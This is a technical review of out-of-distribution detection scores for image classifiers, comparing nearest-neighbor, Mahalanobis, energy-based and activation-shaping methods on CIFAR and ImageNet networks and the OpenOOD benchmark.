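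Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, the density of OOD inputs, in advance. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the region where familiar data are dense, and never appear inside it. $p_{\text{out}}$ is then constant outside that region, so the probability there depends only on $p_{\text{in}}$. A larger $r_k$ means a lower estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$, so a cutoff on $r_k$ is equivalent to a cutoff on that estimate.

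The equivalence holds for estimated probabilities, which approach the true ones only if the bank grows without limit and $k$ grows too, but more slowly. The assumption about OOD inputs is a bigger limitation, because near-OOD inputs concentrate close to the familiar data. A region with many familiar inputs may therefore have even more unfamiliar ones, which would make a low $r_k$ misleading.

### The 2022 comparison with Mahalanobis

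Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on the same networks. The table gives the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. In the rows with contrastive training, the Mahalanobis figure is for SSD+, a detector that applies the Mahalanobis score to contrastively trained networks.

| Familiar data and network | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 29.2% | 37.9% |
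| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, contrastive training | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, contrastive training | 38.5% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 38.0% | 63.2% |

The results differed widely between datasets. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five OOD datasets, including house numbers, where it missed 9% of the images and the nearest-neighbor score missed 28%. Its average was worse because it did very badly on two collections of scenes.

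Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to dropping the Gaussian assumption. They used the Henze–Zirkler test to check whether each class's activations come from a multivariate Gaussian, and it rejected that hypothesis for every class at the 5% level. With enough data, the test can reject the hypothesis even when the activations are close to Gaussian, so the result doesn't show how much the assumption hurts detection.

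Later results suggest that part of the gap came from the unit-length scaling. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, applied the same scaling to the Mahalanobis score and found that it beat the nearest-neighbor score on three ImageNet networks, even with the full training set in the bank. On a ResNet-50, the AUROC was 0.84 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.80 for the nearest-neighbor score.

### What contrastive training adds

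Ordinary classifier training can leave the activations of one class widely spread. Supervised contrastive training pulls the activations of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. Familiar images then form tight clusters with emptier space between them, and an unfamiliar input that falls in that space is far from even its nearest neighbors.

Contrastive training cut the nearest-neighbor score's FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis figures improved by similar or larger amounts, so the benefit isn't specific to neighbor distances. Contrastive training also ran longer, with 500 passes through the CIFAR-10 data compared with 100, which may account for some of the gain. Near-OOD images remained difficult. With the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, 39% of CIFAR-100 images still passed as in-distribution.

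A developer who wants these gains has to retrain the network, which gives up the main convenience of a post-hoc score.

### Scaling, the choice of k and the size of the bank

Sun and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using the contrastively trained ImageNet network. Unit-length scaling mattered most, lowering the average FPR95 by 61 points to 38.5%. Without it, almost every OOD image was accepted as in-distribution.

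The method scales each activation to length 1 before measuring distances because familiar images tend to have longer activations than OOD ones. Without scaling, two familiar activations of length 20 at a 30-degree angle to each other are 10.4 apart. An OOD activation of length 4 at a right angle to a stored one of length 8 is only 8.9 from it, so it scores as more familiar. After scaling, the distances are 0.52 for the familiar pair and 1.41 for the OOD activation, which now correctly scores as less familiar.

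The best $k$ depends on how much data the bank holds. For ImageNet it was 1,000 with the full training set and 10 with a random 1% of it, which is about the same share of the bank in both cases. A few odd reference images can make everything near them look familiar if $k$ is very small, while a very large $k$ forces the search into other clusters. Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbors worked about as well as using the $k$-th distance alone.

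Other tasks can favor a much smaller $k$. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) looked for unknown objects in driving scenes by scoring each small region of an image separately. With 100,000 stored activations, about three neighbors worked best.

In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, storing 1% of ImageNet was almost as good as storing all of it. The FPR95 was 54.3% with 1% and 54.7% with the full set for the ordinary network, and 39.2% and 38.5% for the contrastive one. Yang, Kim and Bahk got much less stable results:

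| Network | AUROC, 1% stored | 10% stored | 100% stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 0.448 | 0.370 | 0.778 |
| Swin-B, another vision transformer | 0.836 | 0.714 | 0.859 |

With the smaller banks, the ViT-B results were worse than chance. At 1%, each class has only about 13 stored images, so a $k$ that is too large for the bank could cause a drop. That would not explain why both transformers did worse with 10% than with 1%. Anyone who shrinks the bank should therefore retest the score on their own network.

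### Memory and search time

The bank's size is a strong reason to shrink it. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 activation has 2,048 numbers, so the full bank takes about 10 GB, while one percent of it takes 105 MB. Yang, Kim and Bahk measured a search time of 0.34 milliseconds per image for the smaller bank, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score.

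Even a search of the full bank can take less time than running the network. Sun and colleagues measured a total of 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for MSP on the same network. With 1% of the data, the total fell to 7.0, the same as MSP. Search time is a bigger problem in driving scenes, where every region of every image needs its own search.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) stores each number with 16 bits to save memory, and suggests approximate search, which can skip most of the stored vectors at the risk of missing some true neighbors. Choosing the stored examples more carefully is another option. Galesso and colleagues compared random selection with a greedy method that picks a small set of activations to represent the rest. The two methods performed similarly once enough activations were stored. Detection was still improving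 at a million randomly chosen activations, but by then the search was too slow to be attractive.

### When every neighbor is far away

In a space with many dimensions, the nearest and farthest points can be almost equally far away. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) illustrates this with 50,000 points spread randomly over a cube with sides of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube needs sides of about 0.9958 to contain ten of the points, so a point's "neighborhood" spans nearly the whole range in every dimension. In two dimensions, sides of 0.014 would be enough.

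The density estimate suffers for the same reason. For smooth densities that stay above zero on a bounded region, Zhao and Lai show that the average error in $d$ dimensions is at most of the order

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The first term reflects the size of the ball, and the second reflects the random variation among the $k$ points. With the best choice of $k$, the bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/(d+2)}$, and no estimator has a better rate in the worst case. In 512 dimensions, halving the bound would take $2^{514}$ times as much data.

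Real activations are much less spread out than this worst case. Galesso and colleagues found that neighbor distances in their networks still varied, and that they separated familiar from unfamiliar regions better than a score based on the logits. Reducing the number of dimensions helped a ConvNeXt but hurt a vision transformer that started with the same number, so the dimension count alone is a poor guide to whether neighbor distances will work.

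Ghosal and colleagues try to remove the irrelevant dimensions during training. Their network computes each class's logit from only the $s$ dimensions that contribute most to it, and the detector then uses the ordinary nearest-neighbor score. On CIFAR-100 this reduced the average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3%. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions worked best, and keeping only 5% did worse. Choosing the quarter at random gave an FPR95 of 42.2% and left the AUROC unchanged at about 0.85, so most of the gain came from choosing relevant dimensions.

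High dimensions also produce hubs, which are stored points that appear among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others. *GICDM* (2026) measured them in ImageNet activations from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The most frequent 1% of points appeared in lists of five nearest neighbors over four times as often as the average point, and 10% never appeared. An OOD input close to a hub can be mistaken for an in-distribution one, and Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute the failures on their vision transformer to hubs.

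### Repairing the stored bank

Some stored activations are unusual and make near-OOD images look familiar. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that stored values far from a dimension's average were closer to the values of near-OOD images than to those of familiar images.

Their repair limits how far a stored value can lie from the average. For each dimension $j$, it computes the mean $\mu_j$ and a distance $d_j$ that a chosen percentage of stored values stay within. It then moves any value outside that range to the nearest edge:

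$$z^*_{ij} = \min\bigl(\max(z_{ij},\, \mu_j - d_j),\, \mu_j + d_j\bigr)$$

Suppose the mean is 0, the limit is 2 and a stored value is 6. A near-OOD input at 5 is only 1 away from the stored value, while a familiar input at 1 is 5 away. Lowering the stored value to the limit changes these distances to 3 and 1. Only stored values are changed, not the new input's activation, so this adds almost nothing to the running time. However, a limit that is too strict removes useful variation from the bank.

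For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the repair lowered the nearest-neighbor score's FPR95 by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, without worsening detection of texture images. Liu, Wu and colleagues got their best results by repairing the bank of NNGuide, a detector that combines neighbor similarity with the energy score. The repair reduced NNGuide's average FPR95 from 27.9% to 25.3% on ImageNet and from 9.6% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10.

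Liu, Wu and colleagues treat iNaturalist as near-OOD, but Yang, Kim and Bahk treat it as far-OOD and use harder datasets as near-OOD. On one of these, SSB-Hard, the unrepaired nearest-neighbor score had an AUROC of 0.49 for a ResNet-50 when 1% of the training data was stored. The gain on iNaturalist is therefore weak evidence that the repair would help with unfamiliar images that closely resemble ImageNet's classes.

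## What does the energy score measure?

The energy score uses only the logits that the network already computes for an input, so a developer doesn't have to estimate class means or store a feature bank. The developer needs in-distribution data only to set the threshold.

### The level that the softmax throws away

Liu and colleagues define the energy of an input $x$ with logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_C$ as

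$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c / T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a positive number, usually 1. When $T = 1$, the sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so energy can serve directly as an OOD score.

Suppose a network with three classes gives one input the logits (10, 0, 0) and another (4, −6, −6). The softmax gives both a confidence of 99.99%, but their energies are about −10 and −4. Subtracting a number from every logit raises the energy by that number.

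With $T = 1$, taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability shows how the two scores are related:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \ell_{\max} + E(x)$$

The top logit tends to be high for familiar inputs and the energy tends to be low, so adding them cancels part of the signal. This happened with the CIFAR-10 image and the house number that had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so by the equation their top logits were about 11.2 and 7.1.

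Replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51% to 33% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 80% to 74% for a CIFAR-100 network. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and AUROC fell on the house-number and texture datasets, so much of the benefit depended on where the threshold was set.

Liu and colleagues also tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found that higher ones separated familiar from OOD images less well. This is probably because the energy approaches a constant minus the average logit as $T$ grows, and the average logit is a weak indicator of whether any one class fits the input. As $T$ approaches zero, the energy approaches $-\ell_{\max}$.

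### Does low energy mean high density?

Liu and colleagues describe energy as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", meaning that low-energy inputs are the ones the familiar distribution produces most often. The argument treats the logits as a joint model of inputs and labels:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{\ell_c(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is whatever constant makes the total probability 1. Summing over the classes gives $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, and therefore

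$$\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy would be the same as ranking them by density. Later papers repeat this derivation, including *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024).

The algebra is correct, but its first line is an assumption that ordinary training does not enforce. A classifier's training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if all the logits of an input shift by the same amount. Adding one vector $v$ to the weights of every class, for example, adds $v^\top z$ to every logit. This leaves the network's predictions, confidences and training loss unchanged, but it changes the energy of each input by $-v^\top z$, which can change how the inputs rank by energy. Two networks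 can therefore be identical as classifiers but order the same two images differently by energy, in which case at most one of them ranks the images by density.

In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already pointed out this extra degree of freedom in the logits and used it to build a classifier that also models the density of its inputs. Doing so requires a different training objective. Liu and colleagues avoid that objective because it is hard to optimize, but the density interpretation isn't justified without it.

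"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also argues that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This is roughly right. Suppose the probabilities for an image are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first class is correct. A small training step on the logits raises the first one in proportion to 0.4 and lowers each of the others in proportion to 0.2. The energy falls because the first logit counts most in the sum. If the second class were correct, a step of this kind would raise the energy, so the argument works best for images that the network already tends to get right. It also covers only the training images, because the loss contains no OOD inputs and so nothing in it stops their energy from falling too.

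Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, describe conditions under which the link to density does hold. Li was also an author of the energy paper. They train a network whose activations all have length 1 and model each class as a cloud around a direction $\mu_c$, with the same spread $\tau$ for every class. If the classes are equally common, then

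$$\tau \log \sum_c e^{\mu_c^\top z/\tau} = \tau \log p(z) + \text{constant}$$

The left side has the same form as negative energy. But the equation describes the density of activations, so two very different images with the same activation get the same value. It is also exact only if the activations have the assumed distribution.

Even a perfect density estimate might be a poor detector. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates familiar images from uniform noise. There is little reason to expect such a classifier to be good at telling one kind of photograph from another.

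### A score that mostly follows the top logit

A less ambitious interpretation starts from the fact that the largest term dominates the sum of exponentials. With $T = 1$,

$$-E(x) = \ell_{\max} - \log \text{MSP}$$

When a prediction is confident, the last term is close to zero, so negative energy nearly equals the top logit. Yang, Kim and Bahk tested both as detectors on five networks. The average AUROC was 0.806 for energy and 0.810 for the top logit, and the two differed by at most 0.012 on any network.

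The top logit in turn depends on the length of the activation. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) writes it as

$$\ell_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos(w_k, z) + b_k$$

where $k$ is the predicted class. If the constants are zero, doubling an activation's length without changing its direction doubles every logit. Logits of (4, 1, 0) become (8, 2, 0), and the energy drops from about −4.1 to −8.0. The class and the relative fit to each class are the same, but the input now looks much more familiar.

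*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains why familiar images tend to have longer activations than OOD ones. Training rewards large logits for the correct class, so the network learns to produce long activations for the kinds of images it trains on. However, some unfamiliar or even unrecognizable images also activate the network strongly. The nearest-neighbor score ignores length, so it relies on largely different information from the energy score.

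The formula for $\ell_k$ also contains $\lVert w_k \rVert$ and $b_k$, which don't depend on the input. An OOD image therefore gets a lower energy if the network assigns it to a class with a large $\lVert w_k \rVert$ or $b_k$. *TriScore* (2026) reduces this effect by subtracting each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy, so it requires such data.

When the prediction is not confident, the term $-\log \text{MSP}$ matters. Counterintuitively, if two inputs have the same top logit, the one with the less confident prediction gets the lower energy. An input that fits two known classes equally well can therefore easily pass as in-distribution. In an extreme case with 1,000 classes, an input whose logits are all 3 has an energy of −9.9, while one with a single logit of 9 and the rest at 0 has an energy of −9.1. The first input scores as more familiar even though its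 logits favor no class.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that large logits other than the top one make an input look less in-distribution under MSP but more in-distribution under energy. Which score works better depends on the network. For ResNet-50d, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) reported in *ViM* an average AUROC of 0.78 for MSP, 0.75 for the top logit and 0.71 for energy.

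### Reshaping activations before computing the energy

If a few unusually large activations can produce a large logit, limiting them should help. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the average activation of each unit in the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. On familiar images the averages were nearly constant across units. On OOD images they varied much more, with sharp peaks in some units. ReAct limits every activation to a maximum value $c$ and then computes the logits and the energy as usual:

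$$\bar z_j = \min(z_j, c)$$

Suppose three units each have a weight of 1 for the predicted class. A familiar image with activations (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) has a logit of 2.7, and an OOD image with activations (0.1, 0.1, 3) has a logit of 3.2. Clipping the activations at $c = 1$ leaves the familiar image's logit at 2.7 and lowers the OOD image's logit to 1.2.

On four OOD datasets, ReAct cut the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. Sun, Guo and Li set the limit at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar inputs, a percentile they chose using images of random noise as stand-ins for OOD data. A limit at the 65th percentile raised the FPR95 to 74.6%, which is worse than using no limit. The 90th-percentile limit also reduced classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a developer can avoid this loss by using the original activations to classify the input and the limited ones only to compute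 the score.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, which sets the smallest activations of each input to zero, often 90% of the total. One version, ASH-S, also enlarges the rest. This is almost the opposite of ReAct, which shrinks the largest activations, yet ASH-S did even better on the same ResNet-50, with an average FPR95 of 22.8%. ASH-S also needs no statistics from the training data.

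Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, traced the benefit to the size of the enlargement, which differs between inputs. ASH-S multiplies the remaining activations by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the largest activations}}$$

If the largest activations make up half of the total, $r$ is 2 and the multiplier is 7.4, but if they make up 80%, $r$ is 1.25 and the multiplier is 3.5. OOD images tend to have more of their total in a few large activations, as ReAct's peaks would suggest, so their logits grow less. ReAct and ASH-S therefore seem to use the same difference between OOD and in-distribution activations.

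Xu and colleagues' own method, SCALE, keeps all the activations and multiplies each by $e^r$. This leaves the order of the logits unchanged if the constants $b_c$ are negligible. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) multiply the logits themselves by $r^2$ and take the predicted class from the unmodified network. The table compares the methods on DenseNet-101 networks, with FPR95 averaged over six OOD datasets.

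| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.6% | 68.5% |
| ReAct | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| ASH, removal only | 23.5% | 64.5% |
| ASH-S, removal and scaling | 15.1% | 41.4% |
| SCALE | 12.6% | 39.0% |
| Logit scaling | 12.1% | 37.6% |

Xu and colleagues argue that removing small activations hurts detection and that scaling has to make up for it. In the table, scaling does help, but removal alone also improved on plain energy, so removal isn't always harmful.

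These gains are much smaller for near-OOD images. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, ASH-S reduced the FPR95 from 38.4% to 16.9% on far-OOD datasets but only from 68.6% to 62.0% on near-OOD ones. The methods also depend on activations having the expected pattern. Yang, Kim and Bahk found that ASH performed close to chance on a vision transformer, whose activations are not mostly near zero with a few peaks. Wang and colleagues found that ReAct lowered the AUROC on RepVGG, a convolutional network, from 0.76 to 0.49.

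### Adding what never reaches the logits

Changing the activations cannot recover information that the last layer ignores. A CIFAR-10 network with 512 activations computes ten weighted sums of them, so the logits respond to at most ten independent directions. An activation vector can move any distance in the other 502 directions without changing its energy. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that used these ignored directions to construct images that looked nothing like the training data but that the network still classified with high confidence.

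Their method, ViM, adds a measure of these missing differences to the energy. It finds the directions in which training activations vary most, typically 512 or 1,000 of them, and measures the length of the part of a new activation that lies outside them. This length is the residual $R(x)$. ViM multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that $\alpha R$ averages the same as the top logit on training images, and treats the result as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The OOD score is the softmax probability of that class, which ranks inputs in the same order as

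$$\alpha R(x) + E(x)$$

For a familiar image with an energy of −10 and $\alpha R = 10$, the sum is 0 and the extra class gets a probability of 0.5. An OOD image with identical logits has the same energy, so energy alone can't distinguish them. But if its residual is twice as large, the sum is 10 and the probability rises to 99.995%.

On BiT, a variant of ResNet, the combination worked better than either part:

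| OOD data | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| iNaturalist | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Average of four datasets | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The figures are AUROCs. Texture images had the largest residuals on average and iNaturalist images the smallest, which fits the pattern. Unlike the energy score, ViM needs training activations, which it uses to find the main directions. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 images for this.

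### Training the energy with outliers

A developer who can retrain the network can also control its energy directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on the familiar images together with a large, varied collection of other images, called outliers. They added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\max(0,\, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}}))^2$$

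The first term pushes the energy of familiar images below $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second pushes the energy of outliers above a higher value, $m_{\text{out}}$. If $m_{\text{in}}$ is −20 and $m_{\text{out}}$ is −5, a familiar image at −15 adds 25 to the penalty and an outlier at −7 adds 4. Unlike the ordinary loss, this loss changes when all the logits of an input shift together, so training now determines the energy.

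The average FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100, with little change in classification accuracy.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the energy measures after such training. Let $q$ be the probability that an input $x$ is familiar and not an outlier, given equal numbers of both in training. Ignoring the cutoffs, the expected penalty at $x$ is proportional to $q(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-q)(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$, which is smallest at

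$$E^*(x) = q\, m_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

The optimal energy is thus a weighted average of the two limits and decreases linearly with $q$. It ranks inputs exactly as an ideal binary classifier of familiar images against outliers would. The network can reach this optimum without classifying any worse, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

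The proof describes the ideal solution, which a real network with limited data may not reach, but the two approaches also performed similarly in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with OpenImages, a collection of varied photographs, as the outliers. The average FPR95 over seven other OOD datasets was 18.6% for energy training, 19.6% for a two-way classifier that shared its layers with the CIFAR-10 classifier, and 53.0% for an ordinary network scored with MSP.

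The equivalence also means that the choice of outliers matters. Energy training reduced the share of missed images from 76% to 0.15% on photographs of faces, but raised it from 60% to 66% on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case. Wu and colleagues note that suitable outliers are scarce in fields such as medical and industrial imaging, so they train on altered copies of the familiar images instead, such as rotated ones, and push the energy of the copies above that of the originals.

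## Which score detects unfamiliar images best, and how much depends on the network?

No score is best on every dataset and every network. On recent image networks, scores that use the activations usually beat MSP, but switching networks often changes the results more than switching between these scores.

### How OpenOOD compares detectors

For years, published results were hard to compare because researchers chose different test data. Zhang and colleagues looked at the test sets in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers, including Lee and colleagues, also tuned their detectors on the OOD images they later used for testing.

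OpenOOD v1.5 fixes both the data and the rules. It has four reference datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. For ImageNet, 45,000 of the official validation images serve as familiar test inputs, and the OOD images come from five datasets:

- SSB-Hard (near-OOD) has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's thousand classes come.
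- NINCO (near-OOD) has 5,879 hand-picked photographs.
- iNaturalist (far-OOD) has photographs of plants and animals.
- Textures (far-OOD) has close-ups of patterns and surfaces.
- OpenImage-O (far-OOD) has varied everyday photographs.

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbors $k$. OpenOOD tries each candidate setting on 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 OOD images from OpenImage-O, then keeps the one with the highest AUROC for the final test. These images are set aside for tuning, and the categories of the OOD images do not appear in the test sets. This is much fairer than tuning on the test data, but it assumes that a developer has some OOD examples. It may also inflate the results of scores that need a lot of tuning, because the OOD examples come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets.

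### A ResNet and a vision transformer

The table gives AUROCs with ImageNet as the familiar data. The ResNet-50 figures are from Zhang and colleagues. The figures for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, are from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same protocol. Its main comparison leaves out energy and ReAct.

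| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.741 | 0.908 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 | – | – |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 | 0.770 | 0.928 |

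On the ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score is the worst in the table. It is far below MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and only slightly better than chance on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 networks on the three reference datasets other than ImageNet, and the plain score was below MSP on both groups of images for all three. The gap was largest on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, where the plain score had an AUROC of 0.59 and MSP had 0.80.

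The same Mahalanobis formula is among the best on the vision transformer. MSP performs about the same on both networks, so the transformer doesn't make unfamiliar images easier to detect for every method. Much of the formula's poor performance on the ResNet-50 probably comes from activations of uneven length, since Yang, Kim and Bahk got good results from the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50 after scaling every activation to length 1. Without this scaling, the score doesn't do well on every transformer either. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that its near-OOD AUROC on Swin-T, another vision transformer, is 0.752, slightly below MSP's 0.768.

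Methods that reshape the activations, by contrast, work better on convolutional networks than on transformers. ASH, which removes small activations before computing the energy, had the best far-OOD result of any post-hoc method that Zhang and colleagues tested on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.957, but its AUROC on the ViT-B/16 was only 0.516. They also found that ReAct did much worse on transformers, and they suspect that most post-hoc scores suit the convolutional networks on which researchers developed them. If so, a better score for transformers may exist, and Yahiaoui and colleagues propose one candidate. Their detector groups the training images of each class into clusters, records the range of each activation within a cluster, and counts how many of a new input's activations fall outside those ranges. Its near-OOD AUROC was 0.82 on the ViT-B/16 and 0.83 on Swin-T, compared with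 0.80 and 0.79 for the best of the older methods in their comparison.

### Test images that showed familiar objects

Several popular test sets for OOD detection contain images that are familiar to the classifier. Researchers usually build OOD test sets from categories whose names are not on the classifier's list, but a photograph labeled as a flower may also show a bee, which is one of ImageNet's classes. If a detector accepts that photograph as familiar, it is right, but the test counts its answer as an error.

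Suppose a share $c$ of the supposed OOD images show familiar objects and get the same scores as other familiar images. A detector that separates all the others perfectly ranks these correctly only half the time, so its AUROC is

$$(1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot\tfrac12 = 1-\tfrac{c}{2}$$

If one image in five is mislabeled in this way, even this ideal detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR95 of 19%. A worse detector could score higher than it by flagging the mislabeled photographs for an irrelevant reason, such as unusual lighting. So these errors can change which detector appears best, as well as make a good detector look worse.

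Researchers have dealt with this by checking the images. OpenOOD's CIFAR benchmarks leave out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a collection of scenes because they overlap with the familiar classes. Wang and colleagues had people annotate the images in OpenImage-O, which they created for ImageNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein went further in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (2023). They selected the photographs for their dataset, NINCO, by hand and verified that none contained an object from ImageNet's classes.

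The opposite error occurs with some older OOD sets. They contained resized images with visible artifacts, so a detector could flag the images by their artifacts, regardless of the objects shown. Zhang and colleagues left those sets out.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

No single score is best on clean test data. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbor score had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.753 for ASH. On ImageNet, ASH did better, with 0.782 to the nearest-neighbor score's 0.711. The CIFAR-10 results used a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet results a ResNet-50, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the network or the dataset matters more.

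In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers, and found that the ranking depended on the datasets. Their study was small, but the OpenOOD benchmark shows the same pattern across about 40 methods.

The ranking can also change with the unfamiliar images, even when the networks and the familiar data stay the same. Janiak and colleagues measured the FPR95 of 21 vision transformers with ImageNet as the familiar data. Averaged over all five OOD datasets, ViM was slightly better than the relative Mahalanobis score, at 37.7% against 38.3%. On NINCO alone, the relative score was better, at 42.8% against 51.5%. The top logit, which behaves much like energy, beat MSP on the five-dataset average but was worse on NINCO, at 63.5% against 55.8%. A developer who expects unfamiliar objects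 in ordinary photographs, as in NINCO, would therefore choose a different score from one who looks only at the average.

Detection results also depend on which images count as familiar. In a harder version of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues add images that show ImageNet's classes but look different from its photographs, and a detector should accept these as familiar. Some have blur, noise or other corruptions, some are in other artistic styles, and some come from a later attempt to collect the same kinds of photographs. The near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors, and MSP's fell from 0.76 to 0.61. These scores therefore respond to a change in style as well as to a new kind of object, and a high score could come from either.

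### The same scores on twelve networks

Training can change the results even when the architecture stays the same. AugMix, a training method that blends altered copies of each image into the original, was not designed for OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues still found that it raised a ResNet-50's near-OOD AUROC from 0.760 to 0.775 with MSP and from 0.782 to 0.822 with ASH.

Janiak and colleagues studied the network's influence more systematically. Their main comparison covers twelve vision transformers from several families, all trained last on ImageNet. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over the five OOD datasets, first for all twelve networks and then for each score's best and worst networks. The last two rows give results after dividing each activation by a power of its length, with the exponent $\beta$ chosen from familiar data only.

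| Score | Average | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top logit | 53.0% | 29.8% | 65.9% |
| MSP | 52.7% | 44.8% | 58.1% |
| Nearest neighbor | 40.1% | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 25.0% | 53.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 25.3% | 45.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 26.9% | 44.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 36.1% | 26.9% | 44.6% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 36.0% | 27.1% | 45.4% |
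| Relative Mahalanobis, chosen $\beta$ | 35.8% | 26.9% | 44.8% |
| Mahalanobis, chosen $\beta$ | 35.3% | 25.3% | 45.5% |

Every score that uses the activations directly has an average at least 12 points lower than MSP's. After that, the choice of score matters much less. The averages from nearest neighbor downward span about five points, while each of those scores varies by roughly 20 points or more between its best and worst network. Janiak and colleagues propose choosing $\beta$ for each network, which improves on Mahalanobis++ by 0.7 points.

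The networks that did well were mostly large and had trained on more data before ImageNet. With the plain Mahalanobis score, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 45.7%. One of the same size that had first trained on ImageNet-21K had 35.7%, and a larger one trained the same way had 25.3%. In the EVA02 family, however, adding a stage of ImageNet-21K training before the ImageNet stage raised the FPR95 from 37.6% to 40.8%.

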